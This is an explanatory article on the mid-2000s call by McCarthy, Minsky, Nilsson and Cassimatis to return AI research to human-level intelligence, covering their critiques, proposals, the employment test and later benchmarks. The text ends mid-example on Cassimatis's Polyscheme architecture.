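# The mid-2000s call to return AI research to human-level intelligence

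## Who called for a return to human-level AI, and why?

Between about 2002 and 2006, several senior researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argued that their field had drifted away from its original aim of human-level AI, a machine with roughly the whole range of human mental abilities, and should return to it. The best known of these researchers were John McCarthy of Stanford University, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Nils Nilsson, also of Stanford. McCarthy and Minsky had signed the proposal for the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that historians usually take as the start of AI research. Nicholas Cassimatis, a much younger cognitive scientist, did a good part of the organising.

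Their complaint was about specialised, or narrow, AI, meaning systems that handle one task or one kind of problem. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997. An earlier example is R1, which worked out the parts needed for computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Neither program could do anything outside its job, nor was it designed to.

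By 2000 AI research had split into separate fields. Researchers in speech recognition used hidden Markov models, which treat the sounds of speech as the output of a sequence of unobserved states. They fitted the models to large collections of recordings and compared error rates in blind tests. Vision and robotics had their own mathematics and had grown somewhat isolated from the rest of AI. Much of this change was a deliberate reaction to the 1980s, when companies promised far more than their AI products could do and many of them failed. Afterwards researchers put more trust in theorems, shared test data and statistics than in bold designs. By the mid-1990s they counted about ten areas of AI, with building complete agents and modelling human cognition as just two of them.

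### From McCarthy's complaint to the Dartmouth anniversary

McCarthy made this complaint well before the others. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, a lecture at Stanford, McCarthy (1998) found the slow progress unsurprising but objected to how colleagues had reacted to it. Under pressure to exploit what they already had, many had redefined AI so that people would keep doing parts of the work that a human-level program ought to do. McCarthy thought that taking such definitions seriously held back students above all, presumably because students who learn the narrower definition never try for the larger goal.

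In 2002 McCarthy and Minsky published *An Architecture of Diversity for Commonsense Reasoning* in the *IBM Systems Journal* with Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, and seven others. Common sense is the everyday knowledge and reasoning about objects, people, time and causes that most people share. According to Storry's (2007) summary, the paper argued that no single AI technique could handle it.

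On 14–16 April of the same year, Minsky and Sloman took part in a two-day symposium on St. Thomas, in the US Virgin Islands. Minsky, Singh and Sloman's account of it, *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, was not published until the summer of 2004, in *AI Magazine*. It lists twenty participants, including Douglas Lenat, whose company was building Cyc, a database of more than a million commonsense facts and rules; Roger Schank, known for programs that understood simple stories; and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In their acknowledgements, Minsky, Singh and Sloman credited the "generous support of Jeffrey Epstein" with making the meeting possible.

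The next meeting was part of a regular series, the Fall Symposium Series of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which publishes *AI Magazine*. The 2004 series took place in Arlington, Virginia, on 22–24 October. AAAI lists eight parallel symposia, including "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research", which Cassimatis chaired with Patrick Winston of MIT. The field's original goal was thus one specialty among eight, alongside topics such as pen-based computing and dialogue systems for health.

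A year later, in the association's 25th-anniversary issue of winter 2005, McCarthy published a manifesto for logic and Nilsson an essay on measuring progress by the jobs machines can do. In summer 2006 the magazine published a special issue on the theme of the Arlington symposium. Cassimatis, Winston and IBM's Erik Mueller edited it, and their introduction was followed by seven articles, according to the contents list in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*AI Magazine, Volume 27*).

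Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 project with a conference, AI@50, on 13–15 July 2006. Five of the original attendees came, and participants openly disagreed about the goal of human-level AI. McCarthy thought it was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge, another of the five, did not expect it by then, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a machine that could pass for human in conversation within 25 years. Minsky complained that too many researchers did what was popular and published only their successes. Pat Langley, who had an article in the summer special issue, argued that AI would have to return to its roots in psychology to reach human-level intelligence.

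### Was it a movement?

Russell and Norvig made the call look like a single effort in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, which appeared at the end of the decade. They grouped McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson and Winston as influential founders who were discontented with the progress of AI and wanted it to return to its roots. They wrote that the group called its effort human-level AI, or HLAI, and held its first symposium in 2004.

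The date is probably a mistake. The reference given for it is the St. Thomas report, which was printed in 2004, two years after the meeting. The Arlington symposium would fit the year but not the reference. The word "their" is also doubtful, because Minsky is the only one of the textbook's four founders on the St. Thomas list of participants. McCarthy, Nilsson and Winston are not on it, and neither is Cassimatis.

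Setting out who had a documented part in the main joint efforts gives a more exact picture:

| | Joint paper, 2002 | St. Thomas, 2002 | Chairs of the Arlington symposium, 2004 | Special issue, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | co-author | – | – | – |
| Minsky | co-author | attended | – | – |
| Sloman | co-author | attended | – | – |
| Mueller | co-author | attended | – | co-editor |
| Ken Forbus | – | attended | – | author |
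| Winston | – | – | co-chair | co-editor |
| Cassimatis | – | – | co-chair | co-editor and author |
| Nilsson | – | – | – | – |

These researchers had real ties to one another. The joint paper is the best evidence for a movement, since in it McCarthy, who had spent a career on logic, agreed with Minsky that logic alone would not be enough. Winston gave the later meetings and publications some continuity, and Beal and Winston's *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2009) presented another special issue on human-level AI, this time in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. But the textbook's grouping leaves out Mueller, who links the 2002 efforts to the 2006 issue most directly, and Nilsson has no part in any of the four.

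The group also had no common programme. At AI@50 Nilsson spoke of many routes to human-level AI and thought it good that people were exploring them. In 2009 Beal and Winston still said that their four papers came from different backgrounds and therefore took different technical approaches. "Movement" seems too strong a word for a few overlapping circles of people who shared a goal and a complaint and knew each other's work well enough to cite it.

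### What they thought had gone wrong

Critics' general complaint was that each subfield refined its own technique on the problems that suited it, and that the technique did poorly at almost everything else. They said that supporters of each technique expected it to displace its rivals some day, and that nobody was responsible for the whole. Minsky and colleagues wrote that most researchers had "retreated from that ambitious aim" of giving a machine common sense.

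Ronald Brachman made the most developed version of the complaint. He had run the office at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that in 2002 asked for proposals for systems combining knowledge, reasoning and learning. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) started from a view common at the time, that a field with a shared vision 25 years earlier had become "a loosely connected set of distinct specialty areas". So far as this was true, it was plainly bad for a general AI society and its big conferences, but Brachman argued that the real damage was to the study of intelligence. He held that intelligent behaviour comes from many components working together, none of which is intelligent alone. If researchers divide the field by component, nobody has the job of studying how the components interact, and every specialty could succeed while the field as a whole missed its purpose.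 As remedies, he proposed systems integration, work on architecture (the overall design that makes the parts work together) and grand challenges that no single specialty could meet.

The argument depends heavily on its premise about components. A researcher who expects one general learning method to produce the whole range of abilities has much less reason to worry about the split, since progress on that method in any subfield would carry over to the others. Something like this had already begun during the 2000s, when machine learning tools proved useful in vision, robotics and language, and the subfields started borrowing from each other again, although no one had designed a common architecture.

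Those who called for the return did not fully agree on why research had moved away from human-level AI. McCarthy blamed the demand for quick results, and Minsky blamed the pull of popular topics. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, gave a more historical explanation. He argued that early researchers made extravagant predictions, and each time these failed, people blamed their tools and switched to new ones, such as neural networks, simulated evolution or robots that react without planning. Every switch left another faction that knew little about the others.

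Concern about integration extended well beyond people who wanted human-level AI. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, called getting components to interact in larger systems the most important challenge facing the field, though the goal was robust applications. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, also put architecture and integration at the centre, on the optimistic grounds that the field now had a full toolbox and could stop fighting over tools. A year later, as president of the association, Mackworth (2006), in *AI@50*, took the "struggle and debate" among researchers as a sign of health. Many people agreed that the parts should fit together, but far fewer thought the goal should be to build a mind from them.

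### Objections at the time

The obvious objection was that specialised work was going very well. During the Gulf crisis of 1991, US forces used an AI planning tool called DART to schedule transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo, and DARPA said that DART alone had more than repaid its thirty years of spending on AI. In 2005 the robot car Stanley drove itself 132 miles across the Mojave Desert. According to dblp, the issue of *AI Magazine* after the one on human-level intelligence had articles on building protein models, underwriting insurance and allocating police. At AI@50 Eugene Charniak, a language researcher, said that statistical methods had taken over language processing because they worked. Peter Norvig pointed to a team that had produced usable machine translation between Arabic and English even though none of its members spoke Arabic.

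Those calling for the return did not deny any of this, but they answered that success on a task need not bring general intelligence closer. Ben Kuipers of the University of Texas had made this point at St. Thomas, when some participants wanted to begin with a practical product such as a search engine. He feared that someone would find ad hoc tricks that worked well enough, as had happened in most earlier projects, and that nothing more general would come of it. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats good products as proof of progress towards a mind. But it left those making it in an awkward position, because a speech group could show its error rate falling every year, while nobody could say how far a design for common sense had got. Nilsson's employment test, which measures the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, was one attempt to make such progress measurable.

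A harsher objection came from Kassan, a computer scientist outside the field. *A.I. Gone Awry* argued that the human-level goal was futile and that fifty years of trying had produced "nothing but promises and failures". The article ran in *Skeptic* magazine, which sent it out again in its newsletter in August 2006, shortly after the anniversary celebrations. Kassan started from the news that Jeff Hawkins, inventor of the PalmPilot, had founded a company to build intelligent machines modeled on the brain. The target was therefore all AI research since 1956, and the article does not substantively address McCarthy's and Nilsson's essays.

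Kassan divided AI into three branches and tried to show that each was stuck.

- The human cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At a single line of code for each, a program to simulate it would be some 25 million times the size of Microsoft Windows, and large software projects usually fail at far smaller sizes. Nobody had yet managed a computer model of the nervous system of a worm with about three hundred neurons.
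- Programs that manipulate symbols fail on ordinary language. A committee denies a group a parade permit "because they feared violence"; change "feared" to "advocated" and "they" becomes the group. Telling the two apart takes knowledge of the world, perhaps without limit. Cyc, the most serious attempt to supply such knowledge, had missed Lenat's forecast of human-level breadth by 2001.
- Robots had not reached the behaviour of a six-month-old baby, and claims that they matched insects were doubtful.

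The comparison was with aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers' first flight, there were jets and commercial airlines, and pilots had broken the sound barrier.

Kassan, like the callers, described a field that had splintered into independent parts, most of whose work had little to do with the original goal. Both said its programs had no common sense, but they disagreed about what to conclude. None of the callers seems to have answered the article directly, but they had a general answer to the charge of futility. McCarthy was not surprised that work on so hard a problem was slow. Nilsson, in *Routes to the Summit*, compared human-level AI to an unconquered peak and added that most expeditions begin with dreams. This defends the attempt but offers no evidence that the peak can be climbed. Minsky argued more specifically that machines meant to start with almost nothing and learn the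 rest had failed because nobody yet knew how to build one, and that the idea itself might be sound.

Kassan's calculation about lines of code has a weakness that a reader could have spotted in 2006. Kassan admitted that the program for a brain might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but dismissed the distinction as unimportant. It matters because programmers have to write code, while a learning system can set its own numbers from examples. The large neural networks of later years are fairly short programs that use billions of numbers learned this way.

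## What did McCarthy and Nilsson ask researchers to do?

McCarthy and Nilsson asked for different things in the same anniversary issue in 2005. McCarthy told researchers and funders how to judge basic research and which method he favored. Nilsson proposed a way to measure how close machines had come to human-level intelligence, and was less particular about the method.

### McCarthy's manifesto

In his one-page "The Future of AI—A Manifesto", McCarthy asked colleagues to judge basic research by how far it advances human-level AI, and not to let near-term applications dominate the field. He told DARPA and the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, to be patient. He thought the best hope was logical AI, his own programme of stating what a machine knows as sentences of mathematical logic and having it reason from them, but he allowed that neural networks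 "may also work".

McCarthy asked researchers to be patient but did not promise a date for human-level AI. In slides for a talk in March 2004, McCarthy (2004) estimated when it would arrive as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He argued that it would not come from more of the same, such as computers a thousand times faster, more axioms of the kind Cyc already had, or bigger neural networks. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

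McCarthy wanted researchers to work on small problems that reveal a lot about how intelligence works. He called them Drosophilas, after the fruit flies used in genetics. Funders could fairly ask how to tell which research advances a goal that may be 500 years off, and this was the closest McCarthy came to an answer. It helps researchers choose topics, but it doesn't give funders a metric to track.

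### Why everyday problems need a different logic

The preference for logic rests on a distinction McCarthy drew in *From Here to Human-Level AI* between two kinds of problem. In a bounded problem, a person decides beforehand which facts matter. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's orbit from Newton's law of gravitation has already chosen to ignore the gas escaping from the comet, and needs a new theory to include it. Adding probabilities does not remove this limit, because someone still has to list the possibilities. McCarthy thought that almost all, and maybe all, experimental work in AI dealt with bounded problems.

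Everyday problems have no such limit. McCarthy's example was an exam question about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants students to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. Anyone grading these answers has to know about falling bodies, shadows, string and janitors, and nobody could have listed every relevant fact in advance.

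People assume that whatever seems irrelevant is irrelevant, and drop the assumption when they learn otherwise. Ordinary mathematical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. McCarthy therefore wanted nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a program can withdraw conclusions in light of new facts.

A stock example shows the difference. Suppose a program starts with the facts that birds fly unless they are abnormal in some way, and that Tweety is a bird. Nothing indicates that Tweety is abnormal, so the program concludes that Tweety flies. Then it receives the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal in this way. The earlier facts are still true, but the program has to give up its conclusion.

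McCarthy's own method for this, circumscription, makes "no sign that Tweety is abnormal" precise:

Circum(E; C; P; Z) = E(P, Z) ∧ ∀P′ ∀Z′ (E(P′, Z′) → ¬(P′ < P))

E stands for the axioms taken together, C for the terms that keep their meaning (bird, penguin), P for the property to keep as rare as possible (being abnormal), and Z for whatever may change (flying). P′ < P means that everything abnormal under P′ is also abnormal under P, but not the other way round. The whole formula means that the axioms are true and no other way of making them true has a strictly smaller set of abnormal things. With a slightly fuller set of rules, McCarthy derived the desired result that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins.

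McCarthy had hoped that the simple rules about abnormality that work for birds would also be enough for reasoning about actions and their effects, but when he tried them, they were not. He called the success of nonmonotonic logic so far "moderate". He also thought it clear that people do not use logic as their basic inner language. The largest gap between people and programs was in heuristics, the know-how that tells a reasoner which of many possible steps to try. In 1959 he had proposed giving programs this know-how in the form of plain statements, but in almost forty years nobody had been able to start. This looks like his most damaging admission, since a program with perfect axioms is of little use if it cannot work out which steps to try.

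He defended logic partly by calling it "the most awkward—except for all the others that have been tried". His better reason was that if researchers reached human-level AI through logic, people would understand how to represent what a machine needs to know, whereas a system that learned or evolved to that level might perform as well without anyone understanding how.

### What became of his two examples

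The manifesto listed playing Go at master level and learning science from the Internet as two things no program could then do. Programs can now do both, though logical AI contributed little to either.

McCarthy thought that people play Go by breaking the board into smaller positions, analysing each separately and then working out how they affect one another. Researchers had hardly begun to formalise this process, and he blamed that for Go programs being weaker than chess programs. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its programmers trained one neural network to propose plausible moves, at first by imitating human games and later through play against itself, and another to estimate who was winning. A search procedure then used both to look ahead. The programmers had not given AlphaGo a theory of the board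 like McCarthy's. A successor in 2017 learned without human games and became stronger than the original.

The other example was more ambitious. In a Stanford lecture of November 2005, *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy complained that no program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. One attempt from the following years stayed fairly close to McCarthy's way of thinking. Nilsson (2010) recounted in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that researchers at the University of Washington built TextRunner, a program that turned sentences into logical relations. Given a sentence about who founded eBay, it extracted the relation "founded by" and the two names it connects. TextRunner collected hundreds of millions of such statements from 500 million web pages, but this fell far short of understanding physics.

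Large language models got much further. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the Web. Their developers then train them on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. A common test of these models is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that clever outsiders could seldom find the answers, even with a search engine. People with doctorates in the subject score about 70% on the most carefully vetted questions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% in November 2025. By 2026, scientists were using such models to help design experiments.

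That seems enough to say that McCarthy's example no longer holds, though he probably imagined a program that could work through a textbook by itself, and the developers of language models do much of the teaching. He was more accurate about neural networks than about logic. He said in 2004 that they "should work eventually" if they took a more general approach, though he underestimated how much size would contribute. The worry about success without understanding remains the most relevant, because nobody can yet inspect a large network and tell what information it contains or how it reaches its answers.

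### Nilsson's employment test

In his essay "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson argued that a machine with human-level intelligence could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. Anyone serious about building one, he argued, has to accept that most paid tasks could then be automated.

Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with his "employment test", which measures the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, reprinted the passage in which he proposed this. To show that he meant all kinds of jobs, he listed 22 from America's Job Bank, including computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, marriage counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. The full bank had more than 1,500, according to his slides, *Human-Level Artificial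 Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and replied in advance, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

The reply answers people who say they want human-level AI but object to the list. It is weaker against people who reject the goal. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, held that human thinking is "not in short supply" and that machines already outdo people in many areas, so matching humans was an odd goal and in some ways too modest. Nilsson's answer in 2010 explained why the work would continue, but didn't address whether it should. He said that employers would always want something cheaper than people, and that scientists would keep building models of the mind to understand it.

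The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) took up that question in *The Turing Trap*. Starting from Nilsson's claim about automation, he warned that machines that replace workers instead of helping them could concentrate wealth and power and leave everyone else unable to improve their position. Nilsson had seen part of the problem, as he expected total output to rise and wrote that society would have to find ways to give its members a just share.

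### One system that can learn any job

Nilsson wanted researchers to build a single, general "educable" system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs, rather than chase a high score by building a separate machine for each one. The system would start with as few built-in abilities as possible, though still an extensive set, and these had to include the ability to improve through learning.

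Nilsson's clearest reason for wanting one system comes from a challenge he set in 1996 and repeated in the 2010 book. He asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory. It had to do, or learn to do, any task people might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs. Its builders could not give it a program for every task, because they could not foresee what people would ask for. The same must be true of most jobs, since they also involve unforeseen requests.

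Specialised programs still had a place in this scheme. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) had already predicted general programs that would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. An educable system would not need to be good at arithmetic if it could learn to use a calculator.

On what to build in, the later book goes into more detail. Nilsson agreed with something Minsky wrote in 1961, that a learning system needs a series of problems of growing difficulty, each solvable by fairly simple combinations of the methods it learned on the ones before. He also took over a list from the roboticist Rodney Brooks of four abilities to aim for:

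- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
- the dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Nilsson thought that once machines had these abilities, people could educate them as they educate children, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Such machines would start with much more than a baby machine does, so Minsky's objection that nobody knew how to build a baby machine applies only in part. But much of the difficulty then lies in building the initial abilities, which Nilsson admitted would be very hard to achieve.

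### What does the score count?

"The fraction of these jobs" can mean several things. For example, an invented economy has four jobs, which employ 10, 20, 30 and 140 people. Machines can do all of the first two jobs and 80% of the tasks in each of the other two. Every task in a job takes the same amount of a worker's time.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Job titles that machines can fully take over | 2 of 4 | 50% |
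| Workers in those jobs | (10 + 20) of 200 | 15% |
| Tasks, weighted by workers | (30 + 0.8 × 170) of 200 | 83% |

The machines are the same in every row, so a newspaper could correctly report either that AI does five-sixths of all work or that it can replace fewer than one worker in six. Nilsson's wording fits the first row best, but that row weights a job with ten workers the same as one with 140.

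The same ambiguity affected his forecasts. A few years later, an interviewer for the forum LessWrong asked Nilsson when machines would reach human-level intelligence. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI*, he instead estimated when AI could do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people, giving a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Readers asked whether a job that only one person in the world does should count as much as any other. They also noticed a problem with weighting jobs by how many people do them, since the weights change as machines take over jobs.

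Nilsson addressed part of this problem. He knew that many jobs would disappear, as making buggy whips had, so he proposed testing whether machines could do a job, even if no one had automated it. An evaluator could then keep using a fixed list of jobs. But jobs also change without disappearing. When a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, the worker spends more time on the rest and often picks up new ones. After twenty years, the list describes work that few people do. An evaluator must either let the list go out of date or update it and no longer be able to compare scores from year to year.

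A more basic problem is that a system can score high without being general. Fifteen hundred specialised machines could together pass the test even if none of them could learn a new job. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, describes a "Kludge AI" made by joining the best narrow programs together. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and would not necessarily apply what it learned in one field to another. The post still leaned towards Nilsson's test as a definition of AGI. Nilsson's advice on what to build makes clear that he did not want a kludge, but his test does not rule one out. His office robot of 1996 would fill this gap, because the evaluators choose tasks that the builders did not foresee and forbid them to reprogram the machine.

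MIRI also proposed giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial licence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, explained in a chapter for the OECD why this can mislead. People design such exams to tell human candidates apart, so they leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. A machine may therefore pass a law exam but be unable to notice that a client is upset. This is a good objection to exams but a weaker one to Nilsson's proposal, because he asked for acceptable performance of the job itself.

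### Two current measures of paid work

Nobody runs the employment test as Nilsson described it. The closest equivalents are two benchmarks from 2025 that give AI systems real paid work.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as a quality that a paying client would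 accept.

When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1% (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*), roughly double the 8.3% of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

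Weighting is a problem here too. Scale AI reports a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project, but the totals imply an average of more than 25 hours and nearly $600. A few large projects therefore make up much of the work, but each counts the same as a small one. If agents succeed mostly on the small projects, they can do less than 16% of the total hours of work.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses shorter and more clearly specified tasks. Its 1,320 tasks, which experienced professionals drew from their own work, cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At GDPval's release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and later models have scored higher.

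The gap between the two benchmarks is about what we would expect from the invented economy. GDPval counts tasks, while the Remote Labor Index counts whole projects, in which one bad part can make the whole project fail. Nilsson's unit, the job, is larger still. A paralegal also has to find out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and remember what happened two months earlier. Neither benchmark includes physical work, but at least eight of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs are mainly manual, including dishwasher and roofer's helper. In one way, though, the benchmarks suit his purpose better than his own test does. Each score belongs to a single system that has to work across many fields, so a builder cannot get a high score by adding up the successes of separate machines.

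## How did Minsky and Cassimatis propose to combine AI's methods?

Nilsson left open much of what should go inside an educable system. Minsky and Cassimatis both thought that no existing technique could produce human-level intelligence by itself. Minsky wanted to collect many techniques and give the machine knowledge of when to use each. Cassimatis thought a small set of mechanisms might be enough if researchers could combine them tightly.

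### Matching methods to problems

Minsky opened the St. Thomas symposium with a chart, the causal diversity matrix, which sorts problems by how many causes are at work and how much each one matters. In simplified form:

| | Few causes | Many causes |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a small effect | Easy | Statistics, neural networks |
| Each has a large effect | Logic | Intractable: find a better representation |

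Statistics suits tasks like telling whether a patch of an image is skin or cloud, because a program can add up weak evidence from many pixels. Checking that a computer program is correct suits logic, because changing a single bit can change everything the program does. Minsky put reasoning by analogy with past cases in the middle of the chart. He and his colleagues thought that much social reasoning might belong there, because it is too messy for axioms and there is too little data for statistics.

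They admitted that techniques often worked outside their assigned places on the chart, as statistics already did in parsing sentences. This is a more serious flaw in the chart than they acknowledged, because where a problem falls on it depends on how someone represents the problem. A system that learns its own representations can make a problem suitable for statistics even if it first looked unsuitable.

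### Six layers and a ladder

After the meeting, Sloman wrote nine short scenes, mostly of increasing difficulty, that a machine with common sense should be able to handle. In the first, a person climbs a ladder, takes a box from a high shelf and climbs down. In the second, the box is too far to one side, so the person has to climb down and move the ladder. Later scenes add questions, such as why the person is climbing. "To get the box" is a sensible answer, while "To increase my height above the floor" is correct but useless. Later still, the ladder is too short to reach the shelf at a safe angle, and a second person offers to hold the bottom. By the end, the person has built a ladder with loose rungs, refuses to climb it and can explain why.

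Minsky's cognitive architecture, his overall design for a mind, had six layers. He did not apply them to the ladder, but the work might divide like this:

- **Reactive:** automatic responses, such as shifting weight when the ladder wobbles.
- **Deliberative:** reasoning about the outside world, such as working out where the ladder should stand.
- **Reflective:** managing that reasoning, such as tracing a failed plan to a wrong guess about distance.
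- **Self-reflective:** knowing one's own abilities, such as that one cannot climb the ladder and hold the bottom at once.
- **Self-conscious:** comparing oneself with others, such as judging that the other person is stronger.
- **Self-ideals:** measuring one's actions against role models, such as asking whether a careful parent would let someone use the loose ladder.

The system first classifies a problem and then activates a "way to think", a package of knowledge, representations and reasoning methods suited to that type of problem. Other parts of the program, which Minsky called critics, detect particular kinds of failure. For example, if a ladder is too short, a critic might switch the system from reasoning about space to reasoning about people, so that it looks for someone to help. Several ways to think run in parallel, so the new one already has a representation of the situation to work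 with. Sloman's own design was similar and had three main layers.

Two participants, Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum, pointed out that nobody had said what the components would be. The design needed a good list of ways to think, but the meeting produced only examples. Others asked whether one reflective layer would be enough. Minsky answered that theories of the mind still explained so little that researchers should add parts now and simplify later.

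Ben Goertzel rejected this advice in *RE* (2004), an email from the last day of the Arlington symposium. Goertzel had previously worked on AI at the company Webmind, where an overcomplicated theory had led to software too large to maintain and tune. Goertzel now wanted the simplest design from which the various abilities of a mind would emerge.

Push Singh, Minsky's doctoral student and co-author, built a version of the architecture. In the thesis *EM-ONE* (2005), Singh arranged critics in the same six layers and used them to control simulated robots that build a table together. This showed that the layers could run as a program, but not that they would scale, since Singh examined one small scenario in detail and had to supply the critics and the example stories they used.

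### Toy worlds, Cyc and baby machines

Singh had proposed such a simulated world at St. Thomas. The inspiration was two children playing with blocks, who have to consider both whether they can reach a block and whether to help with the other child's tower or knock it down. Critics objected that a world of blocks has too little variety. Lenat suggested a simulated house or office, as in the computer game *The Sims*. Others preferred to start from a useful application, which prompted Kuipers's warning about ad hoc tricks.

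Most participants eventually agreed to begin with the simple world, and many liked the idea of a personal teaching machine as a later application. Goertzel's email gives an example of what Kuipers feared. A colleague had hand-coded a language module for a commercial project and now had to replace it with one that could learn. Goertzel thought having to produce useful results along the way kept researchers from going far in a wrong direction, but could also slow them down greatly.

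Some participants thought that even the simple blocks world would require hundreds of thousands or millions of facts about space, time and people. Lenat estimated that an adult's common sense might require 100 million facts. By that estimate Cyc, with just over a million, was about 1% complete. Lenat hoped that thousands of volunteers would supply the rest.

Other participants doubted that Cyc had the right kind of knowledge. Jeffrey Siskind thought it lacked what a program needs to interpret a visual scene, and Schank thought axioms were a poor basis for analogies. Minsky expected that each item of knowledge would also need notes on which problems it helps with, which ways of thinking can use it, when to trust it and how to adapt it. A collection of 100 million items would need hundreds of millions of these notes.

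Minsky objected to the growing popularity of "baby machines," which start with very little built in and are meant to learn common sense. His examples were genetic programming, which evolves programs by random variation and selection; robots that learn by associating what they sense with how they move; and chatbots that try to learn language from thousands of conversations. He argued that they had all stalled because their ways of learning were inadequate. Minsky and colleagues wrote that "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," whereas human infants are already equipped to think about why they succeeded or failed and to change accordingly.

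### Cassimatis and the cognitive substrate

Cassimatis agreed that intelligence requires many methods, but doubted that anyone could collect and connect them all by hand. In his article for the 2006 special issue, he called this the profusion problem. His example was a program that answers questions about football schedules. A fan may ask for the Pittsburgh Steelers' first game after the World Series, after a daughter's birthday or after the next full moon, so the program needs information about baseball, the fan's family and the moon. McCarthy's barometer question raises the same difficulty.

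There were also too many algorithms. A program that held conversations typically used hidden Markov models to recognise speech, search to find the grammatical structure, and logic or probability to work out what the speaker wanted. These tasks depend on one another, because a guess about what someone wants helps identify the words they said. If each method sits in its own module and only passes messages to the others, no method can influence the steps inside another.

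Cassimatis proposed the cognitive substrate hypothesis. It holds that once a machine can solve a particular, fairly small set of problems as well as people do, the rest of human-level intelligence can be achieved much more easily by adapting the same mechanisms. His first guess at the set was reasoning about time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causes, uncertainty, beliefs and desires.

The main argument came from evolution. People think competently about airplanes, parliaments and stock markets, but none of these existed when the human brain took its present form, and evolution is too slow to have produced new mechanisms for them since. People must therefore think about them using older mechanisms, which presumably evolved to deal with objects and other people, together with whatever adapts those mechanisms to new subjects.

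Language offers some support. The linguist Ray Jackendoff showed that the same few concepts can describe many kinds of change. For example, John can go into a room, he can go from sober to drunk, and $100 can go to him. Psychologists found that people consistently matched the word "respect" with a vertical picture, perhaps because they imagine looking up to someone.

The argument from evolution shows less than Cassimatis needed. It makes it likely that old mechanisms are enough for new subjects, but gives little indication of how many there are or how hard they are to adapt. The most important old mechanism might be a powerful general way of learning, in which case the argument would favour a baby machine, provided someone could work out how it should learn.

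### How Polyscheme works

Cassimatis tried to build a substrate in a cognitive architecture called Polyscheme. He started from the observation that very different algorithms can use the same four basic operations, or common functions:

- **Forward inference:** work out what follows from the current beliefs.
- **Subgoaling:** look for facts that would settle whether something is true.
- **Simulating alternate worlds:** suppose that something is true and work out the consequences.
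- **Identity matching:** find other objects that might be the same as this one.

Each of Polyscheme's modules, called specialists, can perform these operations in its own way. For example, a specialist for recognising objects may contain a neural network. For forward inference, the specialist feeds an object's features into the network and reads off the category. For subgoaling, it returns the features that would help decide the category. To simulate an alternate world, it feeds in features the object does not have. For identity matching, it retrieves earlier objects of the same category.

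The specialists all focus on the same proposition at any one time. In an invented example, a robot running Polyscheme has to decide whether Sloman's ladder is safe.

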